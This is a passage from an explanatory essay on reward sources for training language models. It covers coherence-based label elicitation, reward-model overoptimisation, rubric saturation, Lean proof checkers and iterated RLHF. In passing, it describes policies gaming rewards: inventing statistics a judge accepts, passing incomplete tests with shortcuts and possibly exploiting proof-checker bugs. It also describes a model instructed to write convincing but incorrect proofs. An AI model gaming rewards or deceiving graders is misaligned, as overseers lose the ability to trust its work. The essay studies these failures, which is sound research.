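Mutual predictability has an obvious loophole, because labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. The second part is therefore a penalty, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, which counts contradictions. Two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B isn't better than A. The method maximises

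$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$, usually 20 to 50, sets the balance between the two.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current ones. The example may already have a label, which lets the method correct earlier mistakes.
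3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by some amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early stops the search from settling too soon on a mediocre set of labels. With the published settings, the method accepts a change that lowers $U$ by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% by the thousandth.

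The results surprised Wen, Ankner and colleagues so much that they checked whether correct labels had leaked into training. Llama models that learned from ICM's labels scored 77.0% at judging solutions to school maths problems, compared with 78.1% for those that learned from correct labels. At spotting common misconceptions, the scores were 90.9% and 92.0%. At judging which chatbot response was more helpful and harmless, models that learned from ICM's labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for those that learned from crowdworkers' labels.

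They also chose a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which author was male. Five annotators got about 60% right, while ICM, which produced labels without human judgements, got about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. The researchers chose this task because the bloggers had reported their gender, so they could check a model's answers on something it does much better than people. Experiments on assisted human judgement have mostly lacked such tasks.

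Finally, they used a version of ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant using a reward model built from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants similar scores on average. The first did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. This is impressive for a method without human labels, though the scores came from only one reward model. People also still wrote the description of what to look for and the rule about contradictions.

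### Why labels that fit together may be right

ICM scores labels without checking whether they are true, so its accuracy needs an explanation. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers one based on compression. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to mark 1,000 statements as true or false, and most have no pattern, so writing one down takes about 1,000 bits. If the labels follow a concept the model already has, the model can predict most of them after seeing a few, so a much shorter description is enough. Only about a million sets of labels can have a 20-bit description. If one of those also matches a good number of known correct answers, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the set is probably right about the other statements too.

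Coherence acts as a regulariser because it rules out almost every arbitrary set of labels. ICM has no known correct answers to compare its labels with, but Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining plays that role. The model learned which ideas go together from text by people who mostly knew what they were talking about, so in their view the supervision is already inside the model. They proved that a prior closer to the process that generated the data gives a better worst-case guarantee of accuracy, but they only conjecture why maximising coherence without any correct labels should work.

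One of their experiments suggests that coherence can help a model judge work that is too hard for it. They asked GPT-5 for solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced maths. Some solutions were honest attempts, and others were deliberately "incorrect but convincing". A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters rated the deceptive solutions higher when it scored each one separately. But when the researchers measured how much the other solutions in a group helped the judge predict each one, the honest groups scored higher. A false argument can look plausible alone and still fit badly with other arguments on the subject. However, GPT-5 was simply instructed to deceive, and a policy trained against this test might learn to produce falsehoods that fit together.

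The most coherent answers can also be less accurate, even without any deception. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Everyone else chooses mustard or another sauce for burgers and, independently, ketchup or another sauce for fries, with equal chances. Mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, since each of the other four has only 17.5%, so a search for the most coherent pair of answers picks mayonnaise twice. But guessing mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries would be right more often on each question, 35% of the time instead of 30%.

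A more serious worry is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that most false belief systems contradict what the model learned in pretraining, but they leave open whether this is enough to identify the truth. It seems least likely to be enough for mistakes that most people share, because the pretraining text contains them too.

### Which concept does the model find?

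Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed one task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one containing the word "sun". The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem gives no special weight to the sun.

A single sentence of instruction would fix this, but somebody has to supply it. The same is true of any standard that depends on a choice rather than a fact, such as a company's refund policy or how much risk a patient is willing to accept. A pretrained model may know every refund policy that companies commonly adopt, but it can't work out which one a particular company chose. Greater ability doesn't help, because the missing information is about the person or organisation, not the world in general. Wen,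 Ankner and colleagues accept this and suggest that people write the principles, that ICM label which responses follow them, and that people then check whether the model has interpreted the principles as intended.

That last check matters because a model can settle on the wrong concept even when the instructions are clear. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods on datasets containing another concept that a method could easily find instead of truth. In one dataset, each statement from a fact-checking website had a label for accuracy and another for political leaning. All the methods sorted the statements by political leaning when prompted to do so, and nearly all of them still did when prompted to judge accuracy.

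They also took pairs of right and wrong solutions to school maths problems and added a distraction to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the distraction was a character who agreed with that solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent, or *salient*, in the model's own representation.

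Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM. They used a method that needs less compute, repeatedly feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples, and that had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. They also left out methods that fine-tune the model, including weak-to-strong training. ICM might therefore do better, but it searches for a concept that makes labels predictable, and political leaning makes them very predictable. A few reliable labels could in principle lead a method to choose accuracy over political leaning, but one method they tested learned from correct labels on an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and still followed political leaning.

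Such failures would be hard to notice in practice. Canavan and colleagues had the correct labels, so they could see that the models had sorted statements by politics. Someone using these methods on questions beyond human ability would see only confident, consistent answers.

### Eliciting ability and creating it

In all of these experiments, training mostly *elicits* ability, meaning it brings out something the model could already represent but didn't reliably use. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that this can happen in a small neural network. They assumed that pretraining had narrowed down, but not pinpointed, where the relevant feature lay in the student's representation. A weak teacher's outputs were then enough to find it, and the number of examples needed depended on the size of the narrowed region rather than the much larger space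 of all possible inputs. The teacher's errors partly limit the precision that the proof guarantees.

A stronger model can also learn from how training changed a weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning and uses the change as a reward for a larger one. If training doubled the probability that the small model gives to some word in a solution, the larger model receives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, for writing that word in the same place. The method improved stronger students, whereas copying the small model's answers could make them worse. It can fail when the small model's improvement is irrelevant to the kind of text the larger model writes.

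Elicitation can still lead to new ability if the elicited skill is judging. A model may recognise an elegant proof that it would write only once in a thousand attempts. If a reward model elicited from it can pick out that one attempt, reinforcement learning can make such proofs common, and the policy can then attempt harder ones. The limit is then the best work the model can recognise, which may be well beyond what its human supervisors can judge. But a search for coherent labels can't reveal whether an untested drug works if the answer doesn't follow from anything the model has learned, so someone has to run a trial.

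## Why does a fixed standard stop working as the model changes?

A reward model can start out judging responses better than the people who labelled its data and still become a poor guide later in the policy's training. It learns from one set of responses, but training then pushes the policy towards whatever responses it scores highest. Training reinforces a high-scoring response whether the response is good or the reward model has overrated it.

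Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to a prompt. The reward model scores each one as its quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to about zero over all 1,000 responses, but the highest-scoring response will score about 4.6, with 2.3 points from quality and 2.3 from error. Choosing by quality alone would have found a response with a quality of about 3.2. Picking the highest-scoring response selects for the reward model's errors as well as for quality, even though the reward model is no less accurate than before.

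In this example a higher score still means a better response on average, so more training would waste effort without doing harm. True quality falls only if the link between score and quality changes as the responses change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length to illustrate this. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Both problems are forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

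### How true quality rises and then falls

Tracking true quality during training would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

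They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite, so the policy's weights never change. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score first rose with the proxy score and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves describe the gold score well:

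$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

A score of zero is the starting policy's average. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors undo that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

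Take the reinforcement learning curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, values picked only for illustration:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −4.3 |

The peak comes where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, which here is about $d = 10.3$. By $d = 28$ the policy is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. Under the formula, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. For any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a policy that stops at half the peak distance gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one that stops at twice the peak distance keeps only 61%.

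One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a very small proxy chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. When it chose from 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, not errors in the labels themselves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. More capable policies might not follow the same curves.

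Quality can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on a fixed set of human preferences. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. Quality again rose and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When they allowed the policy to move a long way, it was usually at its best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact equation.

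### How far can training go on a fixed amount of data?

More preference data should make a proxy more accurate and let training go further before quality falls. Gao and colleagues saw this, but found no clean rule for how much further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

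$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If response quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $N$ random responses beats the average by about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ can do about as well as choosing the best of $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses, so they cannot help the policy choose among more than that. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2M$ therefore limits how much the policy can improve.

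The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8. This justifies about twice the KL divergence from the starting policy and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. A developer who raises the budget faster than this risks overoptimisation, while raising it more slowly gives up some of the improvement that the data could support.

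The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but real reward models generalise. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the rule on real models, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for one in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line. A curve in plain $\log M$ did almost as well, so the test shows only that returns diminish very quickly. They used no human labels and optimised by selecting or reweighting responses that a fixed model had already written, so the rule still needs testing on policies in training. The rule also applies only when developers choose the comparisons in advance, without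 using the results of earlier ones.

### High scores for bad work, missing criteria and tied scores

Overoptimisation is only one way a fixed reward can fail. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for revising rewards during training, distinguishes failures of validity, coverage and informativeness. Suppose a rubric for persuasive essays gives marks for specific evidence, a clear structure and an answer to the main objection.

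- *Validity* fails when bad work scores highly. The policy learns to invent statistics, and the judge model accepts them as specific evidence.
- *Coverage* fails when the policy does something that no criterion mentions. It might begin flattering the reader, and the rubric would neither encourage nor discourage this.
- *Informativeness* fails when the scores no longer separate better responses from worse ones. Every essay now has evidence, structure and an answer to the objection, so they all get full marks.

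A failure of validity makes the policy worse, because training reinforces the invented statistics, whereas a failure of informativeness stops the policy from improving. Reward models like those of Gao and colleagues have no maximum score, so their proxy scores could keep rising long after quality had begun to fall. A rubric has a maximum score, and once the policy reaches it, further improvement earns no more reward.

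If the policy writes eight essays and each earns 10 out of 10, all eight GRPO advantages are zero, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the policy on that prompt. If one essay ignores the main objection and scores 8, its advantage is −2.65, and each of the others gets 0.38. The policy learns to avoid that omission, but it doesn't learn which of the other seven essays is the most persuasive.

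Rubrics usually saturate one criterion at a time. A criterion that all eight essays satisfy adds the same amount to every score, so the other criteria determine the whole update, even if they are minor. The saturated criterion is still somewhat useful because it will lower the score of any later essay that fails it.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026), which replaces saturated criteria during training, describes a case in which poor coverage caused tied scores. A policy wrote eight video scripts for the same ghost story, and all eight got full marks on a criterion that checked only whether they included the requested elements. The scripts still differed in quality. In one, the final reveal explained the earlier clues, while in another the ghost turned out to represent a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

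### How quickly do scores saturate?

Scores against a fixed standard can stop rising early in training. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in simulated apps, scoring it against 21 fixed criteria. The percentage of criteria it passed reached the mid-90s within about the first 25 of 100 training steps and stayed there.

Tian and colleagues tested whether saturation lasts. They took 940 cases in which all eight scripts had earned full marks on one or more criteria, and had later versions of the policy write eight new scripts for each request. All eight new scripts earned full marks in 56% of cases after the first of two passes through the training data, and in 66% by the end of training. Full marks in a single group are therefore partly luck, but the criteria became less informative as training went on, even though the policy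 was by then training on their replacements.

Changing the rubric does not always prevent saturation. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that alternated on a fixed schedule between answering prompts and writing rubrics. The share of 100 test prompts for which every response got exactly the same score stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. A second method switched to improving the rubrics when scores bunched together, but about a quarter of all groups of responses were tied. Every response scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of those ties, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. Ding and colleagues described two kinds of uninformative rubric, too strict early on and too easy later, and the second was much more common here.

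Some ties are correct. If a policy answers a simple arithmetic question correctly eight times, all eight answers deserve the same score. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how much the responses in a group differed, and blamed the rubric only when varied responses received nearly equal scores. Responses with different wording can still be equally good, so this test may sometimes flag a rubric that is working properly.

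### Can developers delay the failure without changing the reward?

The simplest remedy is to stop training before true quality falls. This prevents the decline but does not raise the peak, so the true reward in the worked example still cannot exceed 3.1. Developers also cannot identify the peak from the proxy score, because that score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall. They need an independent measure, such as having people compare samples from different stages of training.

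When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the curve of gold score against distance, but it did not raise the curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. One likely reason for it is that the penalty applies to every change to the policy, whether the change improves the responses or exploits the reward model.

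Larger reward models and more data raised the curve of true reward, but it still eventually fell. In the reinforcement learning experiments, $\alpha$ was about the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. Small reductions in $\beta$ have a large effect. In the worked example, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from $d = 10.3$ to $d = 20.1$ and raises the maximum true reward from 3.1 to 5.0. More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the same comparisons four times did not help.

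Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a response only if they all rate it highly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying the random starting weights and the order of examples. They tested three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four models give a bad response 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.2, while all five give a good response 0.7. The average is higher for the bad response (0.76 to 0.70), but the lowest score is higher for the good one (0.70 to 0.20).

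They also made a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither the lowest score nor the disagreement penalty led to overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

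These are good results for a method that takes little compute, but they cover a limited amount of optimisation. Five proxies trained on the same data will also share many of their mistakes. If all five have learned that longer answers are better, the lowest score will still reward length, just as a panel of human judges can agree because they share a mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

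None of these remedies makes a saturated rubric informative again. Developers could instead start with a harder rubric, so that the policy takes longer to satisfy it. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests something close to this. The researchers first let a rubric change during training, then trained again from scratch with the final version held fixed. On a set of difficult health questions, the changing rubric raised accuracy from 8.83 to 13.02, but the fixed version raised it only to 9.04, or 5% of that gain. On a second benchmark, the fixed version achieved 21% of the gain. The researchers suggest that a rubric works best when it matches the errors the policy is making at the time. If so, no single version would suit the whole of training.

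### When is a fixed reward good enough?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports a theoretical result that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that the criteria completely fail to predict. This means no fixed rubric works for every possible goal, but it leaves open whether a rubric will fail at the job it was written for. A rubric for medical answers, for example, does not have to predict the quality of poems.

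Fixed rubrics often produce most of the improvement that changing rubrics do. Across three sets of tool-use tasks, the model that Gandhi and colleagues trained averaged 41.2 before training, 52.7 after training on a fixed rubric, and 53.3 after training on a changing one. Almost any reward might have produced some of that improvement. On one set of tasks, training on random scores raised success from 69.4% to 74.0%, though the fixed rubric raised it to 81.1%. The small difference between the fixed and changing rubrics is also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not measure how much results vary between training runs. The changing rubric had a clearer advantage, 55.7 to 52.0, when they used the judge's verdicts to reward individual steps instead of whole attempts.

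The rubric may have worked so well despite saturating after 25 steps because the model had already learned most of what it could from the rubric by then. Another possible explanation is that a 95% pass rate on 21 criteria still leaves about one failure per attempt, if all the criteria apply, so many groups would still have contained some difference to learn from.

The results for video scripts more clearly favour changing the rubric. Fixed rubrics raised the average score by 8 to 9 points out of 100 over the untrained model, and Tian and colleagues gained almost 4 more points by replacing saturated criteria. Scripts can keep improving in ways that the original criteria don't cover, whereas a task in an app is finished once the agent has done what the user asked.

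A fixed reward is therefore most likely to be good enough when training is short relative to the amount of preference data behind the reward, or when the standard is a requirement that a response either meets or doesn't. The same survey suggests keeping broad criteria such as factual accuracy and safety throughout training, and revising the detailed checklist items that depend on what the model can currently do.

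## Does a mechanical checker have the same ceiling?

A program that checks formal proofs is an external reward source that never has to change during training. It can correctly accept or reject a proof of a very hard theorem, even though it cannot find a proof of an easy one. The competence argument therefore fails at its third premise, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on mathematical skill. The drift argument is also much weaker here, since the rules of logic apply even to proofs that nobody foresaw.

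### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It treats each statement as a *type* and a proof of that statement as an object of that type (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P first and a proof of Q second. A proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes any such pair and returns it in the opposite order. The *kernel*, the small program that decides whether a proof is accepted, confirms that the function returns a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. If the function returned the proof of P twice, the kernel would reject it because the first item must be a proof of Q.

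A longer proof needs more of these comparisons, but they don't get harder. The kernel checks each step without using the reason for it or the overall plan of the proof. Users rarely write the objects by hand. They give commands called *tactics*, which build the objects, and the kernel checks the result. A faulty tactic can therefore waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass.

### From board games to proofs

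Researchers had already trained systems on rewards of this kind in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its reward. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to know which moves were good. AlphaZero became better than any human player. Self-play also kept the results informative, because AlphaZero's opponent improved as fast as it did.

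A proof checker has a low ceiling on any one theorem, because the theorem's difficulty is fixed and every valid proof passes. Once a policy can prove the theorem reliably, it has little left to learn from proving it again. The policy keeps improving only if a person or a program keeps supplying harder theorems.

Hubert and colleagues dealt with this in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. They first trained a network with 3 billion parameters to predict code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning followed:

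1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements.
2. AlphaProof took a statement and tried either to prove or to disprove it. The network suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained, and a search program used both to decide which lines of argument to explore.
3. Lean checked the result.
4. The network trained on the successful proofs and disproofs, then tried more statements.

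AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into separate goals, only the longest branch counts. Branches of 3 and 10 tactics score −10, while branches of 6 and 7 score −7, so AlphaProof learns to divide problems evenly. Translation errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

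This phase took about 80,000 days of computing on Google's AI chips. AlphaProof's success rate on problems outside its training data rose throughout, to well above that of the network that had only imitated people. With two minutes of search per problem on one chip, the final system proved 27.9% of a set of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Twelve hours of search per problem raised this to 39.4%. AlphaProof could also train on variations it generated of a harder problem before trying it again. With an average of 500 chip-days per problem, this method raised the share to 56.1%.

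At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. A second system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, but the checker didn't limit it there, since Lean would have accepted a valid proof of either. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other systems have since proved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam in Lean.

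### Proofs that no person had found

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

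A mathematician reading a hundred pages a day would need almost seven years to get through that much. One independent checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. They used software to confirm that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib (Lean's shared library of mathematics), and that several separate checkers accept the proof. They also had to be sure that Mathlib's statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and for this they relied on experts who had examined it.

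They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people briefly found many of them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. A bug that let false proofs through would be especially harmful in training, because a policy that found it by chance would be rewarded for exploiting it again. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to, but built a new checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. This checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof. Its guarantee assumes that set theory is sound, which few mathematicians doubt.

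Two months earlier, OpenAI had published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof from an internal AI system and a Lean version of that proof. The proof shows that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

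Both cases show that a mechanical checker can certify work that no person had managed to do. They are weaker evidence about training, because the developers have not made public how much rewards from proof checkers shaped the models. Human knowledge certainly contributed. Torres cites reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. AlphaProof is better evidence that a policy can learn from a checker, although its problems were much easier.

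### What people still have to supply

A checker can confirm that a proof matches a statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. Suppose a mathematician asks for a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the Lean version is mistakenly written with "numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of this trivial theorem. Experts translated the 2024 olympiad problems for AlphaProof by hand. AlphaProof's automatic translator was right on the first attempt for about 60% of representative olympiad problems, according to a summary of the AlphaProof paper by DAIR.AI, an AI education site. That is accurate enough for producing practice problems, but not for someone who needs a particular theorem proved.

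Tests for computer programs have another weakness, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. The average number of tests in Wen and colleagues' study of misled graders was 34. A program that gives the wrong output on 5% of inputs would pass that many randomly chosen tests about 17% of the time ($0.95^{34}$), and one that fails on a single input in a million would almost always pass. If a shortcut that satisfies the tests is easier to find than a correct program, the policy will tend to learn the shortcut. A formal proof that the program is correct would cover every input, but somebody would first have to specify exactly what the program should do.

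Matching a final answer against a key is weaker still, since a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or luck. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) faced this problem in *CauSim*, where they trained models to answer "what if" questions about simulated systems. They required the model to predict every variable instead of only the one in question. If a system has ten yes-or-no variables, random guessing gets any given one right half the time but all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. This makes lucky guesses rare, but the reward still doesn't measure the reasoning.

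Even in mathematics, no checker exists for much of what people value. Hubert and colleagues note that research requires new concepts as well as proofs, and leave open how an AI system could learn mathematical taste. The Riemann proof is certainly valid, but Torres points out that the checks do not explain it. A proof that taught mathematicians why the hypothesis is true would earn the same reward.

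### A collapse that was not the grader's fault

Training against a mechanical grader can still make a model worse. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems, giving a reward of 1 to programs the grader passed and 0 to the rest. The share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

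That was a single run, but Lin saw the same rise and fall in shorter runs with different random seeds and with a smaller model. Penalties for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the fall. The first runs used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. Switching to GRPO raised the average final score after ten rounds of training from 11.8% to 20.7%, but the model still lost about 17 points between its peak and the end of each round.

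Lin calls this over-optimisation, but unlike the proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score itself collapsed, so the grader did detect the decline. According to Lin, training narrowed the policy to a few brittle habits that had earned rewards early on and overwrote its broader ability to write code. Once almost every program fails, the tied scores also make it hard for the policy to recover.

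A better grader would not have helped, because this one was already giving higher scores to the programs the model had stopped writing. Stopping training earlier did help, and REINFORCE finished at 22.2% when Lin kept the best version from each round and shortened the next round accordingly.

### Does the skill carry over to work without a checker?

The shortage of checkers matters because practice on checkable tasks doesn't seem to make models equally good at everything else. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

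METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar gap in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something doesn't mean improving at it slowly. One benchmark compares models' ratings of philosophical and other conceptual arguments with experts' ratings. Todd expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. On a set of realistic legal tasks, the best score rose from zero in March 2026 to about 16% in November. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to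 check.

Those who see a growing chasm and those who see a constant lag could both be right. METR's earlier results suggested that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months. If open-ended work improves at the same pace but two years behind, models could handle checkable tasks 64 times as long as open-ended ones. That ratio would stay the same, but the difference in hours would double every four months.

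We also can't tell from progress on open-ended tasks where the skill came from. Todd says models generalise from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, but developers train them on human preferences and rubrics too, which could explain the improvement.

The CauSim experiments are more informative because Astorga and colleagues controlled the training. They had language models write small programs in which some variables affect others, as a drug might affect a tumour. Changing one variable and running the program gives the correct answer to a "what if" question, which nobody could observe in a real patient. The variables had meaningless names, so the model being trained couldn't rely on what it already knew. Training on these programs improved the model's answers to questions about medicine and about systems described in ordinary language, and its scores on other researchers' benchmarks.

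Lin found much less transfer. Gains on the training problems did not carry over to harder programming problems or to problems in languages other than English, whichever training method Lin used. So a shared checker does not guarantee that a skill will spread, even within programming. The CauSim results are more encouraging, because they show that a model can apply a skill to tasks it was not rewarded for. But every question in them had a correct answer, so they do not show that practice with proofs and programs teaches a model to choose a good research question.

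## Does retraining the reward model alongside the policy help?

Developers who have no mechanical checker often use a reward model, which becomes less reliable as the policy's responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. They can keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, but these have no labels, so developers still need a way to determine which ones are good. Researchers have tried labelling the new responses, comparing them with answers that people wrote before training began, and assuming that the policy's newer responses are better than its older ones.

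### Fresh labels in every round

Collecting new labels throughout training is the most expensive option. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied it in simulation. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the reward models that trained the policy 70 million. Each round had four steps:

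1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labels the better response in each pair.
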